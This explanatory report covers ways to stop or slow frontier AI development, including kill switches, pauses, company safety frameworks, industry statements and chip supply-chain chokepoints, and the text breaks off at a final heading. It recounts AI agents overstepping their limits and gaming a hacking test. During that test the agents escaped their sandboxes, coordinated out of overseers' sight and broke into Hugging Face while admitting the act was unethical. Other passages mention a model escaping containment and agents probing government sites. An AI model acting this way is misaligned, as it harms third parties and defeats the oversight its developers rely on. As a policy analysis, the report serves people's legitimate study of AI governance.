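# Emergency circuit breakers for frontier AI development: ways to stop it, and when to use them

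## What is an emergency circuit breaker for AI, and what would it act on?

An emergency circuit breaker for AI is a prearranged way to stop or sharply slow the development of frontier AI. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, including models that companies have not released. The circuit breaker's lever is the means of stopping, such as an embargo on advanced chips or an order to shut down a data centre. Its trigger is the condition that calls for someone to pull the lever, such as an accident or a worrying test result. The name comes from the electrical circuit breaker, which cuts the current when it rises above a safe level. Stock exchanges borrowed the name for rules that suspend trading when prices fall too far.

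People want an emergency circuit breaker for the same reasons they worry about advanced AI. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists loss of control to systems with goals nobody intended, misuse for weapons or cyberattacks, war between states racing for the technology, and extreme concentration of power. All three authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that favours a halt, but their practical point doesn't depend on that view. The equipment for stopping takes time to build, so a government that waits until it wants to stop may be unable to.

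A single organisation can fairly easily combine a trigger with the power to stop, at least on paper. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) makes recommendations for a hypothetical project that would centralise the development of human-level AI. The project would name "tripwire capabilities" in advance and test for them. If a model showed one, deployment or development would stop until the project had effective safeguards. Any staff member who feared imminent and extreme danger could start a short halt through one named contact, and longer halts would need approval from increasingly senior people. This is much harder across the whole industry, because the power to stop development is spread among dozens of companies and governments that have not agreed on a trigger.

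### Stopping development, withdrawing a model, shutting down a system

Public debate tends to conflate these three acts, often under the name "kill switch". Only stopping development prevents the next, more capable model from being built.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, briefly paused its own model training in 2026 after a group of its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the pause, according to the news site Axios in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

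The clearest case so far of withdrawing a released model from its users began on 12 June 2026, when the AI company Anthropic received a US export-control directive covering its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive barred access by any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (CADE Project, 2026) noted that it did not order a general shutdown. But Anthropic could not reliably check every user, so it cut off everyone. *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that the government lifted the controls on 30 June and that Fable 5 returned the next day.

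The order showed that a government can take a frontier model away from the public within hours, but the government and Anthropic disagreed about whether it was justified. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that the evidence amounted to one narrow way around the model's safeguards, which exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. As Anthropic described it, the order covered access to two finished models, not the training of new ones.

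Most engineers use "kill switch" to mean a way of shutting down a running system. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), written for a research centre at Georgetown University, compares it to the systems that halt a refinery or chemical plant when conditions become hazardous. An operator can use a kill switch narrowly or broadly, by blocking one internet address or many, or by disconnecting one chip or a whole data centre. Whoever gives the order must first know where the problem originates and who has technical control over that part of the system.

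Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, told Peter Hall for *What even is an AI kill switch?* that a local kill switch is "technically trivial", since someone can unplug a cable, but that a global one is almost impossible. At OpenAI, a monitor reads the written reasoning of the company's agents and alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, according to Axios in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, is also mostly about running systems. It would require large developers to keep the ability to stop a model from running, end access, suspend a particular pattern of use, or shut a system down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so (*The Law of Stop*, 2026). In *Who,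 If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), the legal scholar Kevin Frazier complains that it remains dangerously unclear what such switches would shut off and who would decide.

Shutting down a rogue AI system already at large and banning further training are separate acts, and neither achieves the other, but one could easily lead to the other. Barnett and his co-authors describe a plan they call Last-minute Wake-up, in which world leaders do little until AI has caused substantial harm. The leaders then deal with the emergency, and afterwards set up worldwide controls on computing to stop further development.

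### Halt, pause and pacing

A halt is a stop with no fixed end date, while a pause is temporary and has either an end date or a stated condition for ending. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a conditional pause in which developers who find dangerous capabilities in a model stop work and resume only once they reach certain safety thresholds. The distinction can disappear in practice, because a pause continues indefinitely if nobody can meet its condition, and governments can abandon a halt after six months.

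Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance without stopping them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up the word in September 2026, during that year's calls for a slowdown. Pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It means that companies take enough time to make their models safe, and that outside evaluators confirm it. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable. Supporters of pacing may therefore oppose a halt outright, so it is a mistake to group them with people who want a pause or a stop. But pacing, pausing and stopping could use some of the same methods, since an evaluator who can confirm that a company is going slowly can probably also confirm that it has stopped.

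### How a frontier model is made

A lever has to act on something, and the candidates lie along a chain that begins years before a model reaches the public.

Specialised machines print circuits onto silicon, factories turn the silicon into AI chips, and builders install thousands of these chips in data centres. Developers then collect and clean a vast body of data. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from that data, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In post-training, developers refine the resulting base model with chosen examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. They combine the finished model with other software and deploy it, sometimes only within the company and sometimes to paying customers. They may give people access through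 a website, or let them download the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, and run it on their own machines. A company cannot take back weights that people have downloaded.

Training is the whole process of making the model. Inference is running it afterwards to get answers or work out of it. Both consume compute, the amount of calculation, which researchers count in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. For a training run the sum is simple:

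compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of time in use × seconds

A training run that keeps 100,000 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second, 40% busy for 90 days uses roughly 3 × 10^26 FLOP. With half as many chips, the same run takes 180 days. A measure that removes some of the chips therefore delays a given model, and only a measure that removes nearly all of them prevents it. Merely stopping new chips from arriving does not affect this run.

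The sum is also why so many proposals start from hardware. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip in 2025, costs around $30,000, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing for a halt. At that price, 100,000 of them cost $3 billion, and they need special cooling and a great deal of power, so they are hard to hide.

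Someone who wanted to stop AI progress could once concentrate on giant pre-training runs, but the *International AI Safety Report* found that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer while they answer. Barnett and colleagues therefore distinguish three capacities an authority might need: restricting training, post-training and inference. If a dangerous model already exists, limits on training come too late, and an authority would need to control inference instead.

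Inference also matters because of AI R&D automation, the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. By August 2026 Anthropic was producing 80% of its code with its own coding tool, and an OpenAI model had cut the company's cost of serving its models by 20%, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted in *Open letters about AI development*. If each generation of AI helps to build a better one, progress may speed up. This loop is called recursive self-improvement, and Amodei believes it has begun across the industry. AI systems doing this research in a data centre are running inference, so a halt that banned only large training runs would not stop them.

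### The levers

Barnett and colleagues sort the tools for a halt into six groups: locating chips, controlling chip manufacture, monitoring how people use compute, monitoring companies by other means (inspectors, whistleblowers, spies), keeping models and methods from spreading, and restricting research itself. They rate the technology's readiness as high for tracking chip shipments and for closing a chip factory in a way that rivals can verify by satellite. They rate it as low for chips that report their own location or enforce limits on their own use. These are preliminary estimates from mid-2025, but it makes sense that the cruder tools are closer to ready.

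*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London international affairs institute Chatham House, asks who will have the authority to act in a crisis. It argues that binding global rules are close to impossible before a crisis arrives. It therefore recommends that states draft treaties now and keep them ready, and give themselves contingency powers that take effect automatically under pre-defined trigger conditions, subject to courts and public scrutiny. Its precedent is an American-led draft on refrigerant gases, which was ready years before countries agreed on the Kigali Amendment in 2016. The paper also recommends "circuit breakers", but it uses the term for a mechanism inside a model that trips when the model starts to produce something dangerous, not for a way to stop development.

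Neither document describes a complete emergency circuit breaker. MIRI's catalogue mostly covers non-emergency measures and barely covers who decides. The Chatham House paper covers authority well but is vague about hardware, and it is unclear whether its "temporary operational restrictions" would cover a training run. The following list draws on both.

| Where the lever acts | What pulling it means | Who holds it | New or existing capacity? |
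|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-making tools | Stop supplying the machines that make advanced chips | ASML of the Netherlands and a few other suppliers; the Dutch, US and Japanese governments | New, after a long delay, since existing factories keep working |
| Chip factories | Stop making AI chips or their specialised memory | TSMC of Taiwan, a few memory makers, and their governments | New |
| Finished chips | Block sales or shipments | Nvidia and other chip designers; exporting governments | New, for the buyers cut off |
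| Installed chips | Switch them off, disconnect them or restrict their use | Data-centre owners, and governments able to compel them | Existing |
| Company decisions | Stop or delay training and internal use | The leadership of each AI company | Existing, at that company only |
| Government orders | Forbid or suspend development | National governments, as far as their laws and borders reach | Either, depending on the order |
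| International agreements | Several states stop together and check on each other | Governments, above all the US and China | Either, depending on the terms |

The rows overlap, because a treaty obliges governments to give orders, which companies then carry out on their machines. Each of those steps takes time and can fail. A company can act without waiting for anyone, but its rivals keep going. Anthropic's published policy reflects this worry. *The Law of Stop* reports that the policy commits the company to delay development "as needed" in only two of its three scenarios about competitors.

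### How fast, and so how early

Whether any of these levers would help in an emergency depends on how fast it acts and, therefore, how early it must be triggered.

The trigger has to come far enough ahead of the harm to leave time to notice the danger, decide what to do and have the measure take effect. The Fable 5 order took effect in a matter of hours, but controls on chips take much longer. In September 2026 Amodei worried that within 6–12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. An embargo on chip-making machines would do very little against a danger that close, because factories would go on producing chips with the machines they had, and every chip already in a data centre would go on running.

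The advantage of the slow levers is that they last. A company can reverse its own pause the next day, but *If Anyone Builds It* estimates that a country that loses access to the chip supply chain would probably need more than a decade to copy it. The same group's draft treaty treats sales of finished chips more leniently than sales of chip-making equipment, because a chip has a short working life and so adds to a country's capacity only temporarily.

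But a lever that takes a long time to work has to be triggered early, when there is the least evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this the "evidence dilemma", because governments may impose useless or harmful measures if they act too soon, but may be too late if they wait for proof. Recursive self-improvement would make the dilemma worse, because AI would advance further in the time a lever took to work.

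## What have AI companies asked for and done so far to slow down?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking every AI lab to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Elon Musk and thousands of others signed, but no leading company paused. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then because nobody had a good use for the extra time. The models of 2023 were too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive anyone much, and he compares slowing down to study them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He now believes that an extra year or two spent on making AI systems behave as intended could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

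The letter wanted a pause at once, whatever tests of the models might show. Later that year Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a pause that would depend on test results. Their scheme, *Coordinated Pausing*, has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software flaws or helping to design biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops work on similar models.
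3. Other developers learn of the result and pause their own work on similar models.
4. The developer isolates the model, works out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes only when the developers reach certain safety thresholds.

Besides pausing training, developers would withhold the failed model, restrict access to similar models that customers already use, and stop publishing related research. Alaga and Schuett say that participating companies should not release the weights of frontier models at all, because nobody can restrict access to weights that people have already downloaded.

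The scheme comes in four versions. Companies could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or agree among themselves to pause under set conditions. They could also all hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any one company's model fails its tests. In the last version, the law would require the tests and the pause.

Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that labs should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But their paper leaves open what "sufficiently dangerous" means and which models count as "similar", so two companies could both sincerely claim to be following the scheme while one stopped most of its research and the other stopped almost nothing.

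### What the companies' own policies promise

The leading developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities that would make them add safeguards or stop. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to require the company to pause or delay training if a model's abilities outran the company's safety controls. Firstpost reported that the third version, released in February 2026, removed that requirement. Anthropic now makes only a weaker promise to delay "as needed" in some competitive situations and not in others. Amodei still says in an essay that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he gives no test for deciding this.

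"Critical" is the highest capability threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. On 7 August 2026, the company determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have critical hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), Astra then had to run under the strictest security rules, with monitoring whenever it used tools, and many Astra workloads stopped until staff could move them to safer systems. Work on the model did not stop entirely, because other training and testing met the new rules. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026).

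A company can rewrite its framework whenever it likes, so a pause clause binds it only for as long as it wants to keep the clause. Removing the clause may not matter much either, since Anthropic paused some of its training that summer and postponed more in November, after it had deleted its obligation to do so.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

Most of the pauses in 2026 followed from a test that went wrong. In July OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. Each task gives an agent software with a known flaw, which it must exploit to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company ran the agents without its usual safeguards to see what they could do. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and was supposed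 to have no contact with the internet or other agents. But the sandboxes shared one service, Artifactory, from which agents could install software.

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and some of these were impossible. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat, as they had also done during training. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the developer did not intend. Most of the activity came from an internal model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and did not plan to release.

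The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed and did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left notes for one another in Artifactory, then reached the internet through it | Around the end of this period an internal team saw some of this activity |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to Artifactory | An alert led staff to the agents' message board; the on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
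| 4–7 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Staff took it offline, rebuilt it and resumed the tests |
| 8–10 July | Built a new message board, reached the internet again and found exposed Hugging Face login credentials | OpenAI was not running its monitors of agents' reasoning on these tests |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face cut off the intruders' access |
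| 16–17 July | Continued to probe OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face announced a break-in; OpenAI got in touch, but only as a customer |
| 19–21 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An alert about unusual use of Artifactory credentials led staff to the agents, and a day later to the link with Hugging Face; OpenAI then announced it |

At OpenAI's invitation, two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at the company examining what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others ran experiments that would probably ruin their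 own task but give the group information.

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without exploiting the flaw. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they obtained each flag. They broke into Hugging Face largely to look for clues about this scorer. OpenAI had never installed the check, so finding clues would have gained them nothing.

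Many agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, or unethical, but joined anyway. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, and over 90% took part. A few refused. The intruders ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's server processes and downloaded four private code repositories, though OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

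METR's account is independent but limited. It covers only about a week, and OpenAI supplied the records and could redact confidential details. The investigators had so much to read that they left much of it to AI models they call "often-unreliable". They did not assess how well OpenAI had responded, so the evidence on that comes from OpenAI itself. The company admits that it should have acted on some of the early signs. It also calculates that if its current monitors had been running, they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

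OpenAI was also slow to switch the model off, even though it wanted to stop and controlled the systems its models were running on. It blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, and by 23 July staff had reported all work with that family of models shut down. But on 29 July, nine days after the block, they found and stopped one more version.

### What the companies asked for

Nearly seven weeks before OpenAI announced the incident, Anthropic had asked for a way to stop AI development. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that on 4 June Marina Favaro, its head of internal research, and Jack Clark, its head of policy, warned that AI systems might soon improve themselves without human oversight. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) highlighted their statement that the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". They did not propose an immediate pause. They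 argued that a pause would hold only if all the leading labs took part and had a credible way to show that they had slowed down. They loosely based this idea on the arms-control agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles.

Sceptics doubted Anthropic's motive. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said the company was not making "a genuine call to slow down" and that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* argued that Anthropic would go on collecting billions of dollars in revenue while its competitors stood still. That is a fair worry about any pause that spares existing products, since it favours whichever company is ahead when the pause starts. But OpenAI, a rival, took up a similar idea within days. The Decoder reported that Altman and OpenAI's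 chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted an international body that could slow AI development.

After the incident, employees of the AI companies issued their own short statement, "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the text, which asks the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (that is, AI R&D automation). The statement does not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out. Its signers want the government to help now with developing ways to slow down, and to decide later whether to use them.

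*Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the signatures that akrolsmir (2026) saved on 28 July, lists 1,134 people, 267 of them anonymous. Most worked at Anthropic (533), OpenAI (330), Google (191) or Meta (62). Pachocki, Amodei and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI, all signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies. Axios reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, so the statement had support from company leaders as well as employees.

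In his September essay, Amodei turned the request into three steps. First, each frontier company would permanently host embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with employee-like access. They would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei cites as a precedent the bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, the one step it could take alone, and in October it agreed to let METR in.

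The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from the same autumn, advocated similar steps across the industry, according to Amodei's second essay. Amodei still calls for a law with embedded evaluators as one of that essay's five principles, so he evidently does not think the accord is enough to bind other companies. Embedded evaluators could tell the public whether a company had kept a promise to slow down, but they could not force a company to make one.

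### What the pauses stopped

OpenAI's pause after the incident consisted of several measures of different lengths. The company first stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It resumed this work piece by piece, as staff found safe ways to do it. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, where it remained on 26 August. Smaller training runs and tests continued, and OpenAI did not announce any stop to pre-training.

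That summer, Anthropic paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks after its models took unauthorised actions on the real internet during hacking tests, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) specifies that the pause applied only to "higher-risk" training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise during reinforcement learning. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August. Anthropic also paused hacking tests of unreleased models, and restarted them with new safeguards.

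The same post describes an earlier, less publicised delay. In April Anthropic froze all changes to its training environments for about a month because staff were producing new environments faster than they could check them. They found problems in more than 10% of the environments and fixed these before putting them back into use. Nobody had called for this pause, and it probably did more good than a general stop of the same length would have, because staff had a specific list of things to fix.

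On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had acted unexpectedly on US government websites. Hours later it paused training of its latest models. The immediate cause may have been something else. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company's incident report linked the pause to an internal model's escape from a restricted training environment on 20 September. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported that OpenAI expected to pause again as new problems appeared, and promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI itself judged whether it had met this condition, which it had also set.

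Anthropic's measures in November were different because no accident prompted them. It postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said it would wait longer if its safety work was not far enough along. This is the only pause of the year known to have delayed pre-training. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the company had used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and that it had also delayed the full internal use of one frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones.

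Anthropic also introduced a waiting period to slow recursive self-improvement. Once it has a new frontier model, it will wait 14 days before using the model to help build later ones. This is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei himself had recommended. If a company finishes a new model every 90 days, a 14-day wait still leaves each model 76 days to work on its successor, while a 90-day wait would prevent it from working on its immediate successor at all. Under either rule, the company's older models can continue to do AI research.

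None of these pauses stopped a whole company from developing frontier AI, and the companies themselves decided what to stop, for how long and on what evidence. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Nolan that the summer pauses were a good first step, but that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

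### Why the companies do not stop together

Events in summer 2026 followed part of Alaga and Schuett's scheme. OpenAI announced a dangerous failure, which led Anthropic to examine its own tests, find incidents there too, and pause some work. But Anthropic paused because of what its own models had done. No company is known to have stopped solely because a competitor's model had failed, and the scheme would need that step to slow the industry.

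Competition is the obvious reason, since a company that pauses alone may lose customers to a rival with a better model. Pachocki wrote that no lab, including his own, had solved the problems of alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In September Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, though Siddiqui thought the companies would find it hard to agree. A letter published that month by the New York State Assembly (2026) asked the labs to negotiate a common pacing framework that third parties could verify.

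Verification matters because a developer would gain the most from training in secret when everyone else had stopped. Fortune (2026) described the aim as holding every company to the same rules at the same time, and noted the long-standing fear that a pause would give China the advantage. An agreement among American companies alone could not remove that fear.

Investors add to the pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic were both reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of around a trillion dollars when they announced their summer pauses. Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, expected that the market would have reacted strongly against a listed company that paused as OpenAI did, partly because the new monitoring used extra compute equal to about 20% of the inference it covered. But after Anthropic went public in early November, its shares rose by about 8% on the morning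 it announced its delay and waiting period. This is only weak evidence that investors will tolerate a pause, because it covers one morning's trading and the delay was short.

US antitrust law also poses a problem for the companies. It restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, and an agreement to build better models more slowly could look like one, even if the motive is safety. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett saw this as a major obstacle to their scheme. They suggested that a third party, such as a shared auditor, might reduce the legal risk by passing on test results so that the companies would not have to deal with each other directly. Amodei also wrote that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. He asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could talk about safety, while Altman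 said safety work need not wait for one.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Whatever its merits, the suit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage even public statements about pausing together. A company faces much less antitrust risk if it decides independently to stop or if the government orders it to.

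## Where can the supply of advanced chips be cut, by whom, and how soon would it be felt?

AI companies find it hard to stop development together, but nearly all depend on the same few suppliers for new chips. A government with power over one of those suppliers could slow nearly all the companies at once, whether or not they agreed. The United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea each have power over suppliers in at least one step of production. Stopping sales of finished chips would affect data centres within weeks, while stopping sales of chip-making machines would take about a year to affect them.

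### From design to data centre

Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips. AMD and Broadcom supply many of the rest, and Google and Amazon design chips for their own use. None of these companies owns a factory that can make the chips, but all are American and subject to US law.

Factories make chips on wafers, thin discs of very pure silicon that come mostly from the Japanese companies Shin-Etsu and Sumco. In a step called lithography, a machine projects a circuit pattern onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive material. The factory etches the pattern into the surface, then repeats the process for dozens of layers. Shorter wavelengths of light can print finer patterns, and the best AI chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which the machine makes by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin. Glass lenses would absorb this light, so the machine steers it with mirrors, which only the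 German company Zeiss can make smooth enough.

ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes EUV machines. Each one is about the size of a school bus and costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *If Anyone Builds It*. ASML (2026) put its capacity for the standard model at around 65 machines in 2026 and planned to raise it by 30%, to about 85, in 2027. Even that won't meet customers' demand in 2027 or 2028 (Nordqvist, 2026, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*). ASML needs Dutch licences to export its machines, but the US government also has leverage over the company because essential parts, such as the light source, come from California.

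TSMC, in Taiwan, dominates the next step, making the chips. Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* gives it 75% of the market for making other companies' chips, against 6% for Samsung and 5% for China's SMIC. These figures include old and simple chips, so TSMC's share of advanced AI chips is almost certainly higher. The possible substitutes are Samsung and Intel. Both had chips of the newest "2-nanometre" generation on sale before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), and Intel makes some of its own in Oregon. Neither could quickly take over Nvidia's orders, because a designer has to adapt a chip to each factory's process and the whole industry is short of advanced capacity. But a halt that left them out would give Nvidia a reason to start moving orders to them.

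An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), memory chips stacked on top of one another and placed right beside the processor so that data reaches it fast enough. Only three companies supply it in quantity. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of the market, Samsung 33% and the American company Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). SK Hynix and Samsung, both under South Korean law, therefore make about five-sixths of it. China's CXMT had 10% of the market for DRAM, the wider class of memory that includes HBM, but no measurable share of HBM.

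Advanced packaging joins the processor to its memory on a shared base. TSMC does most of this work too, using a process called CoWoS. It has raised its target to 125,000 wafers a month, according to *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng, 2026). Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron then build the packaged chips into servers at plants in several countries. Server assembly is the easiest step for other companies to take over, so a cut there is the least likely to last.

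### What China can make for itself

A cut at any of these steps would hurt China less than it would hurt the United States, because China is already cut off from much of what they supply. ASML has never been able to sell China an EUV machine, so SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and exposes each layer several times, which is slower and spoils more chips. The best US-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese-made ones in December 2025, and US designers' output was probably a hundred times larger, according to *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025). Tarun Chhabra is Anthropic's head of national security and was arguing for tighter controls, but the size of the gap isn't seriously in doubt.

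A state-backed company in Shanghai has begun mass-producing immersion DUV lithography machines, the most advanced kind that Chinese factories can use, with a target of about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough* (2026). A month earlier, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had expected commercial-scale production only in the mid-2030s. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) treats the news as an embarrassment for that forecast, but the forecast may still prove right. ASML shipped 131 immersion machines in 2025, and the Chinese ones still rely on foreign parts, mostly from Japan, according to Killian (2026) in *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift*. The first few Chinese machines are for validation, according to James (2026) in *Chinese chipmaking tool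 roadmaps examined*.

China is much further from making its own EUV machines. A Huawei executive has confirmed that the country is developing one, and the start-up Langdao Silex has shown a prototype light source that it promises to commercialise in three to five years, though the prototype performs far below what a factory needs. Experts doubted that China could build a viable EUV machine within a decade, according to Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*. China might also obtain a machine illegally. TechSpot reported that in 2026 the US commerce secretary asked ASML's leaders whether one had already reached the country. A single machine wouldn't change much, since it would need ASML's parts and expertise to keep running. But if the US government can't be sure where a bus-sized machine has gone, it will find chips much harder to track.

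If China refused to join a worldwide halt to chip supply, it would still have its own small, slowly growing supply of inferior chips. That is tolerable for a halt of a year or two, but it might not be over ten years.

### How long each cut takes to work

After a cut, the chips that have already passed that step keep moving towards data centres. So does whatever companies have in storage. The delay is therefore:

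delay = production time remaining after the cut + weeks of stock held further along

The US Semiconductor Industry Association estimated in 2021 that an advanced wafer spends 14–20 weeks in the factory, and that packaging and testing take another six. Today's AI chips may well take longer, because they have more layers and more complicated packaging. Suppose that building and shipping a server takes four weeks and that nobody holds any stock. If a government forbids TSMC to start new AI wafers, the last chips arrive 24–30 weeks later. If it also makes TSMC stop work on unfinished wafers, the last chips arrive after about ten weeks.

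A cut in new EUV machines would take even longer to affect supply. A chip factory needs roughly six months to install and prepare a machine after delivery, and the first wafers it processes then take 24–30 weeks to become working servers. Machines ASML delivered just before the cut would therefore still be adding to supply a year later.

| Where the cut falls | Who could order it | First fall in new chips reaching data centres | What happens after that |
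|---|---|---|---|
| Finished chips and servers | US, as far as it controls the designers; countries where companies build servers | Days to 4 weeks | Almost no new chips for the buyers cut off |
| Advanced packaging | Mainly Taiwan | About 10 weeks | Almost none |
| Deliveries of HBM | South Korea and the US | About 10 weeks, plus any stock of memory | Almost none once stocks run out |
| Chip factories, all work on AI chips | Taiwan; South Korea and the US for substitutes | About 10 weeks | Almost none |
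| Chip factories, new AI wafers only | The same | 5½–7 months | Almost none |
| Spare parts and maintenance | Netherlands, US, Japan | Uncertain, probably many months | Output declines as machines fail |
| New EUV machines | Netherlands, US | About a year | Output stops growing |
| Mirrors for EUV machines | Germany | About two years | Output stops growing |

The figures in the third column are estimates, and most leave out stocks. TSMC or Nvidia might hold a few weeks' worth of chips at several points, and each stock adds to the delay before a cut is felt. Data-centre owners can hold stocks too. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that the company could end up with chips it couldn't plug in because it lacked buildings with power. An owner in that position could keep switching on stored chips for months after deliveries stopped.

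An embargo on EUV machines would only stop chip output from growing, because existing factories would keep working. Even to do that, it would have to cover ASML's upgrades, which let customers get more wafers out of old machines. Only the shortage of machines makes an embargo more effective in 2026. Customers are trying to place orders as far ahead as 2030, according to *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* (Shilov, 2026), so it's unlikely that anybody has spare machines in storage.

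### What someone would have to order

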